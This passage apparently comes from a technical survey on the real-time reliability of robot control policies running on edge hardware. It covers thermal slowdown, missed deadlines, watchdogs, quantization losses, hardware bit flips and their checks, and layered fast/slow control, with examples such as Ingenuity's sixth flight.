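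Sharing memory with the sensors can also slow down a policy that runs well when tested alone. The survey cites experiments in which diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into movements, fell from about 30 cycles a second to between 6 and 12 under realistic sensor load, so each cycle took 83 to 167 milliseconds instead of about 33.

Heat causes delays that develop more slowly but last longer. When a chip gets too hot, it lowers its clock speed and voltage, which is called throttling. Grover and colleagues cite a case in which throughput fell by as much as 60 per cent from its cold-start level, so each call took up to 2.5 times as long. The CPU that handles the sensors can slow down as well, because it shares the chip with the GPU that produces the heat.

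By calculation, if the Thor slowed down this much, eight of the ten configurations that passed the LIBERO throughput test would still pass. But the latency of π0.5 would rise to about one second, and a person could walk 3.2 metres, up from 1.3, before a robot that re-plans after every call responded. A throughput test could miss this added delay. VLA-HWBench does not measure throttling, because most of its timed runs last 90 seconds or less, while a robot may work for hours. The survey's figures come from earlier studies on various hardware, so developers still have to run their own robot at working temperature, with all its sensors on, to learn how much it slows down.

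### How many missed deadlines a controller can tolerate

A control loop can tolerate an occasional late result. Engineers often state the limit as at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive cycles. With m = 1 and K = 5, for example, at least four on-time results must follow each miss. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues state the same rule in terms of deadlines met, which in this example means at least four in any five. They also study a simpler limit on the number of misses in a row.

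The effect of a missed deadline depends on what the motors do until the next command arrives. They can repeat the last command or receive a command of zero, and the computer can finish the late calculation or abandon it. In simulations of four machines, repeating the last command usually kept the machine closer to its intended path than sending zero did.

To calculate how far missed deadlines can push a machine off course, the researchers describe its motion as x[k+1] = Φx[k] + Γu[k]. Here x[k] is the machine's state in cycle k, such as its position and heading, and u[k] is the motor command. The matrix Φ describes how the state changes by itself, and Γ describes how the command changes it. If a miss sets the command to zero, the equation for that cycle becomes x[k+1] = Φx[k]. Each pattern of misses produces its own path, and 100 cycles allow up to 2^100 patterns, far too many to check one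 by one.

The reachable set contains every state that an allowed pattern could produce. Calculating it exactly takes too long, so the researchers find a larger set that certainly contains it. They follow every allowed pattern for a short stretch, such as 16 cycles, and group the resulting states by how many misses have just occurred in a row. They draw a simple shape around each group and continue from these shapes. The greatest distance between the shapes and the path without misses is an upper bound on the deviation.

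One example is a model racing car whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds. The safety limit on its deviation is 0.01 in the model's units. If the controller never misses more than one deadline in a row, the calculated upper bound on the deviation is 0.0070, so the car is safe. If it may miss two in a row, the bound rises to 0.0169. The car is stable in both cases, meaning that it eventually returns to its course, but stability alone does not guarantee that it stays within the limit. Because the bound overestimates the true deviation, two misses in a row may still be safe, but the calculation cannot prove it.

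Testing only a few patterns can instead underestimate the largest deviation. In another example from Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, two random patterns gave an estimate of 0.048, but a larger sample contained a deviation of 0.316.

These bounds hold only if the equations describe the machine well and the missed deadlines follow the assumed pattern. A few small matrices can reasonably describe a motor controller near its normal operating point, but not a policy with billions of parameters. Delays from scheduling may be scattered enough to fit the assumed pattern, but a hot chip can stay slow for minutes. A control task that needs 12 of the 20 milliseconds available to it on a cold chip would need 30 after a 60 per cent loss of throughput, and would then miss every deadline.

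### Watchdogs and the age of an image

A watchdog timer can catch such overruns while the robot is running. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that counts down and stops the robot or restarts the computer when it reaches zero. The control program has to reset the counter in every cycle. If the program crashes, freezes or takes too long, it misses the reset, and the watchdog detects this with near certainty within a known time. This requires no information about how the policy works. The watchdog can still fail through a design mistake, for instance if a separate routine keeps resetting the counter while the policy is stuck.

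A watchdog cannot detect an output that arrives on time but is based on an old image. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and π0.5 processes them in order, one every 405 milliseconds. After a minute, the camera has delivered 1,800 images and the policy has processed 148, so it is working on an image from about 55 seconds ago, even though every call has finished on time. Keeping only the newest image prevents this backlog, but it does not help if a faulty camera driver keeps delivering the same image.

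The remedy is to timestamp each image when the camera takes it and pass the timestamp along with the resulting action chunk. Before each action, the motor controller can then calculate the image's age and reject the action if the image is too old. The age limit is the distance a person may safely cover unseen divided by their walking speed. For half a metre at 1.6 metres per second, the limit is 0.31 seconds. With that limit, X-VLA on the Thor could complete only the first 4 of its 30 actions before needing a newer image. π0.5 could complete none with its standard software, but 5 with the version that takes 44 milliseconds.

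Timestamps can be wrong too. The camera's and computer's clocks may drift apart, which Grover and colleagues list among the effects of long operation. If the computer adds the timestamp only when an image arrives, the image's calculated age leaves out the time the camera took to capture and send it. A faulty driver may also put new timestamps on an old image. Comparing successive images can reveal this, because sensor noise makes separately captured images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

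A strict age limit also rejects outputs that are only slightly late. On the Thor, a limit of 0.35 seconds would reject the output of at least one OpenVLA-OFT call in 20, even with nobody near the robot. A looser limit would cause fewer unnecessary stops, but each additional tenth of a second would let a person come 16 centimetres closer unseen.

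## Errors added by compression and by faulty hardware

Developers often compress a model that is too slow or too large for the robot's computer. The usual method is quantization, which stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. After quantization, a policy that passed its tests at 16 bits runs on slightly different numbers. Faulty hardware can alter those numbers further when a bit flips in memory or during a calculation. In both cases, the robot may receive a wrong output that arrives on time and looks normal.

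### Rounding and overflow

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose a group of a network's parameters, or weights, lies between −0.8 and 0.7. A quantizer can divide this range into steps of 0.1 and store each weight as a whole number of steps from −8 to 7. A weight of 0.234 is 2.34 steps, which rounds to 2, so the network calculates with 0.2. Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, here 0.05. Clipping replaces a value outside the range with the nearest limit, which can change it by much more. A value of 1.3 would need 13 steps, but the maximum is 7, so it becomes 0.7.

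Larger steps avoid clipping but make the rounding coarser. Quantizers therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own step size. If 32 4-bit weights share one 16-bit step size, storage comes to 4.5 bits per weight.

Overflow happens when a result is too large for its number format. An 8-bit signed integer holds −128 to 127, so adding 100 and 50 in arithmetic that wraps around gives −106 instead of 150. Designers usually prevent this by adding the products in a wider register and converting only the total back to 8 bits. The largest finite value in the common 16-bit floating-point format, FP16, is 65,504. Larger results become infinity, and a later step such as subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which spreads to every result that depends on it.

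### Losses that the standard benchmark misses

Most compressed VLA models are quantized after training, with no further training afterward. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) measured the effect on four VLA models in more than 180,000 simulated task attempts. They tested three general methods. Plain rounding works as in the example above, AWQ first rescales the weights to protect the most influential ones, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error. They also tested two methods designed for VLA models. ActQuant gives more bits to the weights that affect actions most, and QuantVLA combines 4-bit weights with 8-bit intermediate values.

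The team ran each quantized policy and its 16-bit original on the same tasks with the same software, so the original's own failures don't count against quantization. The tasks came from LIBERO and from LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera viewpoint, lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording, sensor noise or robot's starting position. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for some configurations.

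| Model | Method | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | plain rounding, 8 bits | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| π0.5 | plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | plain rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 and 8 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | plain rounding, 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
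| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Several configurations with no significant loss on LIBERO lost 1.5 to 4.3 points on LIBERO-plus. QuantVLA lowered the success rate of GR00T N1.5 by 4.2 points, which amounts to about a fifth more failures because the original model already failed in 21.8 per cent of the changed scenes. On the hardest changes, the success rate fell from 56.2 to 43.8 per cent. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small error does no harm while the policy is confident but can change a decision that was already close.

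Quantization does not always have this effect. The general methods caused no measurable loss on any of the four models at 8 bits, and they were safe on three at 4 bits. The two methods designed for VLA models did worse than plain rounding at 4 bits. Their papers had reported good results, but mainly on LIBERO, and neither paper tested changed scenes. QuantVLA also used only 200 attempts, enough to reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points.

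The difference between a compressed model's actions and the original's on recorded images did not predict success, although it would be easier to test. On π0.5, the average action error varied about twentyfold between the general methods, from 0.2 to 3.6 per cent, but success did not differ. ActQuant at 4 bits had about the same error as AWQ (3.3 against 3.6 per cent) but lost 2.3 points on LIBERO-plus, where AWQ lost almost nothing.

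The comparison also gave no warning of a crash. In one AWQ run of 2,000 attempts, one camera frame pushed an intermediate value of π0.5 past the FP16 limit. The overflow crashed the server, and the remaining 68 attempts in that group of tasks counted as failures. The likely cause is AWQ's rescaling, which enlarges some intermediate values. The same frame caused a failure with every AWQ routine tested and with no other method. Two other AWQ runs of the same length finished without such a frame, so a developer could easily have missed the problem. A watchdog timer would at least detect a crash like this one.

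Compression also did not make π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT faster on the Jetson AGX Thor. Memory use fell by half or more, but every 4-bit configuration ran slower than its 16-bit original, by 13 to 42 per cent with one kind of software routine and by up to 93 per cent with another. Smaller weights help when memory access limits speed, as it does when a model generates its output piece by piece. π0.5 instead processes its images and instruction in one large pass. Measurements on a data-centre GPU showed that arithmetic takes most of the time in this pass, and converting the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits adds work. Better routines may reverse the result, as they did for the tuned version of π0.5 that Xu and colleagues timed on the Thor.

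Changing the software that runs a model can matter as much as changing the number of bits. The same 16-bit π0.5 file scored 3.7 points lower on LIBERO-plus with ActQuant's software than with the team's own, but about the same on LIBERO. A safety case that relies on test hours from before such a change therefore needs new tests.

### A few decisive moments

In *Think Before You Distill*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also tested quantized VLA models on the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-plus, and found larger losses. π0.5 with QuantVLA fell from 94.8 to 89.8 per cent. GR00T N1.5 with QuantVLA fell from 75.7 to 66.4 per cent in one part of the paper and from 80.0 to 65.4 per cent in another, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

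They also compared the quantized policy's action at each step of a run with the one the original would have chosen. Most pairs were nearly identical, but a few differed greatly. Substituting the original's action only where the difference was large raised GR00T's success rate from 66.4 to 73.8 per cent, against 81.6 for the original running alone. Substituting it at random steps gave 68.2 per cent, and substituting it where the actions already agreed gave 66.2. This helps explain why the average error over recorded images is so uninformative, since it combines the few differences that affect success with many harmless ones. A robot could not make this comparison while working, because it would need the full-size model on board.

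Perception networks show a similar pattern. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) reduced the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits. DeiT-Small's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 78.9 per cent on clean photographs, from 39.5 to 33.8 per cent with severely altered contrast, and by about 4 points with three kinds of heavy noise. The contrast and noise results are worst cases, not averages, and even the uncompressed model was wrong on most of these images. ResNet50 lost almost nothing under noise, but its file had shrunk by only 7 per cent, so most of it probably remained at full precision.

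The team then added a small set of trainable weights just before the classifier's final output and trained them on ordinary images, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost for contrast, but less than half a point for each kind of noise. The added weights take up about a third of a megabyte, so a company could send them to robots already in use. At 2 bits they could do little, because accuracy on clean images had already fallen to 4.6 per cent. The tests covered only classification, and no robot acted on the answers.

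### Small controllers trained with coarse numbers

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, trained neural network controllers for five simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a one-legged hopper. Controllers with 2 or 3 bits for each weight and internal value performed as well as full-precision ones, and as well or better when the researchers added random noise to the inputs.

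The main difference is that these networks were trained with rounding from the start, whereas a VLA model compressed after training was not. Each calculation during training used rounded numbers, but the training algorithm ignored the rounding when working out how to adjust the weights. Because the controllers learned by trial and error, their rounding errors affected the results they learned from, and they could learn to correct those errors.

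The inputs also differ. A controller for the MuJoCo simulator receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds instead of images. Rounding can remove small noise from these measurements because nearby values become the same number. Kresse and Lampert suggest that training also forces the controller to behave steadily when an input jumps from one step to the next. Some input precision still matters, since HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, needed 8-bit inputs. The robustness test was also narrower than LIBERO-plus, with random noise but no new viewpoints or objects. Most of the quantized networks had fewer units than the full-precision ones, which may explain part of their advantage. The result supports training small motor controllers for coarse arithmetic, but not compressing a finished VLA model to 2 bits.

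### How bits flip

Quantization changes a network in the same way on every run, but a hardware error can appear in one run and not in the next. Many hardware errors are transient, meaning that they corrupt one value without damaging the chip.

Low voltage is one cause of hardware errors. A chip's clock ticks at fixed intervals, and at each tick the registers store whatever signal has arrived. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so a signal may arrive late and the register stores a wrong bit. When a circuit adds numbers, carries travel from the lowest bit to the highest, so the high bits arrive last and are the most likely to be wrong. Low voltage also narrows the margin between 0 and 1 in on-chip memory. Designers accept some of this risk because power falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 0.75 volts saves about 31 per cent.

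Ageing has a similar effect, since worn transistors switch more slowly and use up the spare time designers allowed. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, lists heat stress and worn components among the accidental causes of hardware faults. Radiation can also cause faults. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays reach the ground, and one that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit or cause a brief current spike that a register records as data. A single fault can affect hundreds of lines of memory cells, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training large language models.

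*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of two data-centre GPUs in neutron beams hundreds of millions of times as intense as natural radiation. The tests corresponded to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. Some strikes had no effect, some crashed the program, and others produced a wrong output without warning. For some networks, up to 61 per cent of the errors were critical, meaning they changed what the network detected or how it classified an image.

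The same team tried to reproduce the results in software by flipping single bits. For the object detector YOLOv3, the beam caused missed or false detections at 8.66 times the rate estimated from these tests. One particle can disturb the circuit that coordinates 32 parallel calculations and corrupt all of them. Tests that flip isolated bits may therefore underestimate the danger from radiation.

Short tests can also miss failures that appear in longer runs. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), the accuracy of a small network for recognising handwritten digits stayed at about 82 per cent during 20-minute runs in a neutron beam, but dropped abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours.

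### Bit errors in a planner and a controller

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies how bit errors affect a robot run by two networks. The planner, a language model with 7.9 billion parameters, breaks a task into steps, and a controller with 61 million parameters carries them out. The researchers computed the networks' matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, flipped random bits in the results, and varied the bit error rate, the share of bits that flip.

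According to the paper's introduction, both networks tolerate error rates up to about one in 10 million. But in its detailed results, the planner's success rate dropped sharply at an error rate near one in 50 million. The controller tolerated error rates up to about one in 10,000, which is 5,000 times as high.

Part of the reason is how often the two networks run. The controller chooses a new action at every step, so it can correct a bad one at the next. The planner runs once for many steps, so a wrong instruction can keep the controller on a useless task for hundreds of them. The planner also performs about 52 times as many operations per call, which gives errors more chances to occur.

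The other part lies inside the language model. Large language models produce a few intermediate values far larger than the rest. Normalization then subtracts the average of the values and divides by their spread. A single large error can distort both figures and so change every value in the group. In one example, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values are more even, and in a comparable example an error moved their spread only from 7.05 to 7.21.

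The main testbed was the computer game Minecraft, so the controller may tolerate errors less well on a real machine than the results suggest. A player who swings an axe at the wrong block can try again, and a task could take up to 12,000 steps before it counted as failed, whereas a robot arm that moves the wrong way for one step may hit somebody. Even in the game, errors did little harm while the player was looking for a tree but often ruined the task once it had to strike the same spot repeatedly. The team also tried its protective methods on four other robot models, but mainly to measure energy savings. It ran each experiment at least 100 times, which is enough to show a falling success rate but far too few to find rare dangerous actions.

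### What hardware checks catch, and what they cost

Error-correcting memory protects stored data with check bits, each of which records whether a particular selection of the data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the memory uses the pattern of mismatches to find and correct it. The common version corrects one wrong bit in a 64-bit word and detects two, using eight extra bits, or 12.5 per cent more storage. It cannot detect a result that the processor calculated wrongly before storing it, because the check bits will match the wrong value. In the neutron tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, error correction cut the total error rate about tenfold but did not reduce the critical errors, which came from unprotected parts of the GPU.

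A checksum checks the calculation itself. Suppose the processor multiplies a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. The processor can also get these totals by adding up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and then multiplying A by the column vector (11, 15). If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second row adds up to 101 instead of 93. The check would miss two errors that cancel each other within a row.

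For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the check needs less than a thousandth of the arithmetic used in the multiplication itself. Real software has other overhead, and *V-ABFT* (2026) reports an average slowdown of 12 per cent for its method on Ascend AI processors.

With 16-bit floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two totals differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the check needs a tolerance. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) set one for the 16-bit format bfloat16 by measuring 20,000 fault-free products on one GPU and extrapolating to one false alarm per million products. Khosla then flipped single bits in the results. The check caught 304 of 400 flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its order of magnitude, and none of 600 in the lowest bits. Missing the low-bit flips is often harmless because they change a value by about 3 per cent at most, but the missed exponent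 flips are more worrying. In a 2025 study that Khosla cites, checksums raised an alarm on only one of 15 data-centre machines known to corrupt calculations.

Even one false alarm per million matrix products may be too many. The parts of π0.5 that LoopQ quantized contain 288 layers that multiply matrices. With one product checked per layer and 405 milliseconds per call, that error rate would produce a false alarm about every 23 minutes. The robot could repeat the suspicious multiplication instead of stopping, if it has time before the deadline. Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because both totals must then agree exactly, so a network that calculates with 8-bit integers is easier to check than one that converts its compressed weights back to floating point.

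Range checks add the least overhead. Xie and colleagues add a row of comparators to the chip design to replace any result outside the normal range with zero. They estimate that this adds 0.08 per cent to chip area and 0.10 per cent to power use. The check raised the planner's success rate on a simple Minecraft task from 0 to 85 per cent at a bit error rate of one in 100,000.

The check tests only whether a value could occur, so a wrong but plausible value still passes. Suppose that correct results lie between −127 and 127 and that one of them should be 40. If the bit worth 4,096 flips, the result becomes 4,136 and the check rejects it. If the bit worth 64 flips, the result becomes 104, which the check accepts because it is within the range. If this number were a joint angle in degrees, the arm would turn 64 degrees too far. Replacing a rejected value with zero also gives a wrong result unless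 the correct result was zero.

Narrowing the range of accepted values catches more errors but may reject correct results, especially in a language model with a few very large values. Xie and colleagues therefore transform the planner's weights before use to spread each large value over many smaller ones, without changing the network's normal output. At 0.75 volts, the range check alone restored an average of 71 per cent of the error-free success rate, and combining it with the weight transformation restored 97 per cent.

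Duplicated computation also catches errors that produce plausible values. The processor calculates everything twice and compares the answers, so a transient error in one copy shows up as a difference. The difference doesn't identify the right answer, so the robot has to calculate again or run a third copy and use the answer that two copies agree on. Duplication at least doubles the computing, either in hardware or in time. Both copies must also start from the same random numbers, or correct answers will differ.

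This check also misses common-cause failures, which affect both copies in the same way. Both copies may read the same corrupted weight from memory or run on the same falling supply voltage. Two copies of a quantized policy make the same rounding errors. For example, running the AWQ-quantized π0.5 twice on the frame that crashed the server would have caused the same overflow both times.

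## Fast correction and slow planning

Hardware checks can confirm that a computer calculated a network's output correctly, but π0.5 takes 405 milliseconds per call on the Thor, which is too slow to keep a humanoid upright. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above its ankles, a small lean grows by a factor of about e^(3.3t) in t seconds, where 3.3 is √(9.8/0.9) rounded. The lean doubles every 0.2 seconds and almost quadruples during one call to π0.5. In a millisecond it grows by a third of a per cent, so a controller that runs 1,000 times a second can correct it while it is still small.

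Designers divide control into two layers. The fast layer measures how far the robot is from a target and corrects the difference within milliseconds. The slow layer chooses the target, which may be a goal, a subtask or an action chunk. If r is the target and y the measured position, the fast layer calculates its motor command from the error r − y, in the simplest case by multiplying it by a constant. This calculation does not check whether r is a sensible target or whether y is accurate.

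### From Brooks's layers to two-system models

Early mobile robots usually processed sensor data, updated a map and planned a route before moving. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Rodney Brooks of MIT instead proposed a stack of complete controllers, each with its own path from sensors to motors. The lowest kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. A higher layer could replace a signal in a lower one, but only for a set time. If the upper layers crashed, the robot kept avoiding obstacles.

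Three-layer architectures added long-term planning in the 1990s. Erann Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes a controller that links sensors to motors and keeps little memory, a sequencer that selects the controller's next behaviour, and a deliberator that does the time-consuming planning.

The names System 1 and System 2 in current robot models come from psychology, where they stand for quick and deliberate thinking. In Figure's Helix, System 2 has 7 billion parameters and runs at 7 to 9 cycles a second, while System 1 has 80 million parameters and runs at 200 cycles a second. System 2 writes its summary to shared memory, and System 1 reads the latest version in every cycle.

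NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* paper (2025) reports that System 2 runs at 10 cycles a second and System 1 at 120 on a data-centre GPU. Because System 1 produces its actions in chunks, the higher rate does not show how often it uses a new image. The later GR00T N1.7 was measured at 119 milliseconds per call on the Thor, so a robot that waits for each call would use a new image about eight times a second. Both parts of GR00T belong to the slow layer as defined here, and the motor controllers below them do the fast correction.

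### Two rates on one computer

A small robot may have to run both the fast and slow layers on one module. *LiteVLA-H* (Williams, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) guides a drone with a 256-million-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin. A conventional autopilot keeps the drone level, and the model supplies guidance such as speed and heading. The model takes 50.65 milliseconds to produce one action token and 149.90 milliseconds to describe the scene in a sentence. Processing the image and prompt before the first token takes 47.8 milliseconds, so a shorter action format would save almost no time.

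The paper lists 19.74 actions and 6.67 descriptions a second running together, at 22.1 watts. These rates look optimistic, because the action calls alone would fill each second and the descriptions would fill another. Both rates can hold only if the calls overlap without slowing each other. If the computer ran three action calls and then one description, the drone would receive about ten actions a second, with a 200-millisecond gap between actions around each description. Williams and colleagues recommend putting action calls first and skipping descriptions when necessary. Their timings leave out the camera, autopilot and motors.

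A robot can avoid some of this competition by running the layers on different processors. CogRun, described in *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026), does this on a four-legged robot that keeps learning as it walks through a forest. On the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin, a network learns and proposes actions 10 to 20 times a second. On the CPU, conventional code checks the robot's state and calculates a safe action 200 to 1,000 times a second. The robot follows the network while the nearest obstacle is at least 1.2 metres away and its body is 15 to 45 centimetres above the ground. Otherwise, the conventional controller takes over. The two processors still share memory and heat, so a busy GPU can slow the CPU.

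In 20 trips on which the robot learned to steer from camera images using CogRun, it never fell or hit anything, and it reached the goal 19 times. Two other methods reached the goal 10 times each, with 9 falls or collisions for one and 10 for the other. Twenty trips without a fall or collision are still consistent with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. Like CogRun, the other methods had a conventional fallback, so the comparison is better evidence about how CogRun learns than about the value of separate layers. On the one failed trip, the robot entered ground that it could reach but not handle, and limits on obstacle distance and body height do not cover that hazard.

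### Joining a new chunk to a moving arm

When the slow layer is a VLA model, its targets arrive in chunks, and consecutive chunks may conflict. For example, the current chunk may take the hand to the left of a vase and the next one, based on a newer image, to the right. Switching halfway jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths sends the hand into the vase. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that such jumps occur even when a robot pauses between chunks and get worse when it computes the next chunk while moving.

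Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, proposed a method called real-time chunking, in which the model continues the old movement instead of planning a fresh one. They tested it with π0.5, which returned 50 actions per call to a robot that executes one every 20 milliseconds. The delay from image to result was about 6 actions. If the robot has executed 25 actions since the previous call began, the next call goes as follows:

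1. The computer takes the latest image and starts a call, while the arm continues with the 25 actions left in the old chunk.
2. The software predicts the delay from the longest recent one, here 6 actions.
3. It freezes the next 6 actions of the old chunk, because the arm will execute them before the result arrives.
4. The model refines random numbers into a new chunk over 5 rounds. In every round, a correction pulls the new chunk towards the old one. The pull has full weight for the 6 frozen actions, falls from 0.88 to nearly zero over the next 19, and is absent for the last 25.
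5. When the result arrives, the controller skips its first 6 actions, whose time has passed, and carries on from the seventh.

*Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) calls the three stretches the committed prefix, the soft-conditioning window and the free tail. The middle stretch is there because freezing a few actions often doesn't stop the model from switching to a different route.

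The team made 480 attempts at six two-armed tasks, such as lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts. With real-time chunking, an extra delay of 200 milliseconds did not slow the work, while a robot that paused for each model call got steadily slower as the delay increased. Under added delay, averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. Real-time chunking's corrections raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

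*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved this work into training. They gave the model a random number of actions, from 0 to 10, from the start of each recorded chunk and trained it to produce the rest. On two real tasks the robot did about as well as before, and the total delay fell from 135 to 108 milliseconds. Physical Intelligence used this version in its espresso-making demonstration, according to its *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025).

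All these tests used a computer outside the robot. On edge hardware, the method has less margin for delay. Ten actions of 20 milliseconds cover delays of up to 200 milliseconds, but π0.5 with its standard software takes 405 milliseconds per call on the Thor. The original method can handle that delay, but each call has to finish within half a chunk (about 500 milliseconds) or the arm will run out of old actions. If heat slowed the chip to one second per call, the pauses would return.

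Smooth movement also doesn't mean that a robot reacts quickly. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) points out that an unbroken stream of actions depends only on starting each call early enough. In the example above, calls start half a second apart and take 0.12 seconds, so a person can walk a metre before the robot responds.

### What the layers have to agree on

The two layers need a contract about the commands that pass between them. For a small delivery cart, it could look like this:

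| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | forward speed in metres per second, turning rate in radians per second |
| Limits | at most 1.5 metres per second |
| Age | reject a command if its image is more than 0.3 seconds old |
| No valid command | repeat the last one for 0.1 seconds, then brake |

If one layer sends angles in degrees and another reads them as radians, this format mismatch makes every turn about 57 times too large. Fixed limits would catch most such mistakes, while safety filters apply limits that change with the robot's situation.

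When no new command arrives, what the fast layer should do depends on whether the last command set a position, a speed or a force. An arm that holds its last target position comes to rest, but a cart that holds its last speed of 1.5 metres per second travels another 3 metres in two seconds. With force commands there may be no way to hold still, as in the simulated throwing and balancing tasks that Black, Galliker and Levine used. Braking is also a poor fallback for a drone or a walking humanoid, which needs a sequence of fallbacks.

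Williams and colleagues recommend similar rules for their drone. On the autopilot side, the system should reject old action tokens, limit commands to what the aircraft can safely do, and hover or brake when the model's confidence drops. They did not test these rules in flight.

Helix is harder to fit into such a contract. The summary that System 2 passes down is a list of numbers whose meaning the networks learned in training. A simple program can check how old the list is, but no engineer can say which values are safe. Figure doesn't say what System 1 does if the summary stops changing. System 1 would still receive new images, so it might well continue a task competently just after someone had told the robot to abandon it.

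### Ingenuity's sixth flight

The flight of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity on 22 May 2021 was a hard test of layered control. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so engineers had uploaded the route in advance and could not intervene during the flight. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explained what happened in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* (2021).

Ingenuity's computer estimated position, speed and tilt by adding up readings from a motion sensor, and the flight controller used this estimate to adjust the rotors 500 times a second. Small sensor errors add up too, so a downward-facing camera took 30 images a second to correct the estimate. The software used each image's timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, and treated any difference between the prediction and the image as an error in the estimate.

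About 54 seconds into the flight, one image went missing, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, the ground would have appeared 13 centimetres from its predicted place if the timestamps were off by one image, or 33 milliseconds. The software kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the controller responded to each false correction. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

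The failure was in the image pipeline that supplied the fast controller's measurements. The controller itself worked as designed, and the uploaded route, which was the slow layer, was sound. Ingenuity still landed within about five metres of its target. Grip credits a wide stability margin, since the designers had built the controller to tolerate large errors, including timing errors. The rotors, actuators and power system had enough spare capacity for the violent corrections. The software was also designed to stop using the camera during the last part of the descent, so the false corrections stopped and the helicopter levelled out before it touched down.

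An age limit on images would probably not have caught this fault, because a timestamp that is wrong by a fraction of a second still looks plausible. Persistent disagreement between the camera and the motion sensor would have been a better warning.

### What fast correction cannot repair

Ingenuity's false estimate kept changing, which made the helicopter swing visibly. A constant error is harder to notice. If the measured position y is the true position x plus an error b, the fast layer brings y to the target r, and the robot ends up at x = r − b. A faster controller makes y follow r more closely but does not remove b. A cart whose position estimate is 30 centimetres off will drive smoothly along a line 30 centimetres from its planned path and may hit someone.

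The fast layer does not correct the slow layer's choice of target. If the slow layer chooses a bottle of bleach instead of a bottle of water, the fast layer will steady the hand as it reaches for the bleach. In the CREATE experiments, a wrong instruction from the planner could occupy the controller for hundreds of steps.

A bad plan leaves more time for checking than a bad motor command. In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write plans as lists of steps, such as picking up a block and placing it on another. Before the arm moves, a conventional program called a verifier works through the steps using a formal description of the scene. It rejects a plan if it cannot interpret a step, if a step is impossible at that point, or if the plan breaks a stated safety rule or doesn't reach the goal. One safety rule requires the robot to open the refrigerator before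 it picks up the salmon.

The team measured speed and power use on a Jetson AGX Orin running 4-bit models. The success rates come from a separate set of 200 planning problems.

| Planner | Tokens per second | Median time per plan | Average power | Correct on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.30 | 18.3 s | 17.9 W | 70.5% |
| Llama-8B | 5.01 | 15.9 s | 23.1 W | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.55 | 22.0 s | 26.4 W | 76.0% |

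The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 per cent without the special training. It failed mostly because it proposed steps that were impossible at that point. Llama-8B improved only to 77.5 per cent when it had three attempts in all and could use the verifier's feedback to revise rejected plans. On a real desktop arm, the verifier accepted 19 of 30 plans from the fully trained Qwen3-4B, and the arm completed 14 of them. In the other five, it placed a block badly or the stack grew beyond its reach. In the 11 trials without an approved plan, more than a third of the total, the robot needed something safe to do instead.

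The verifier checks a plan against the description, which a vision-language model wrote from camera images in the arm experiment. If the model confuses two blocks, the verifier may approve a valid plan for the wrong block. The description can also go out of date, because planning takes 16 seconds or more and somebody can easily move a block before the arm starts. Xu, Fan and colleagues did not test perception errors or collisions, and their guarantee covers only the written rules.

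### The case for a single model

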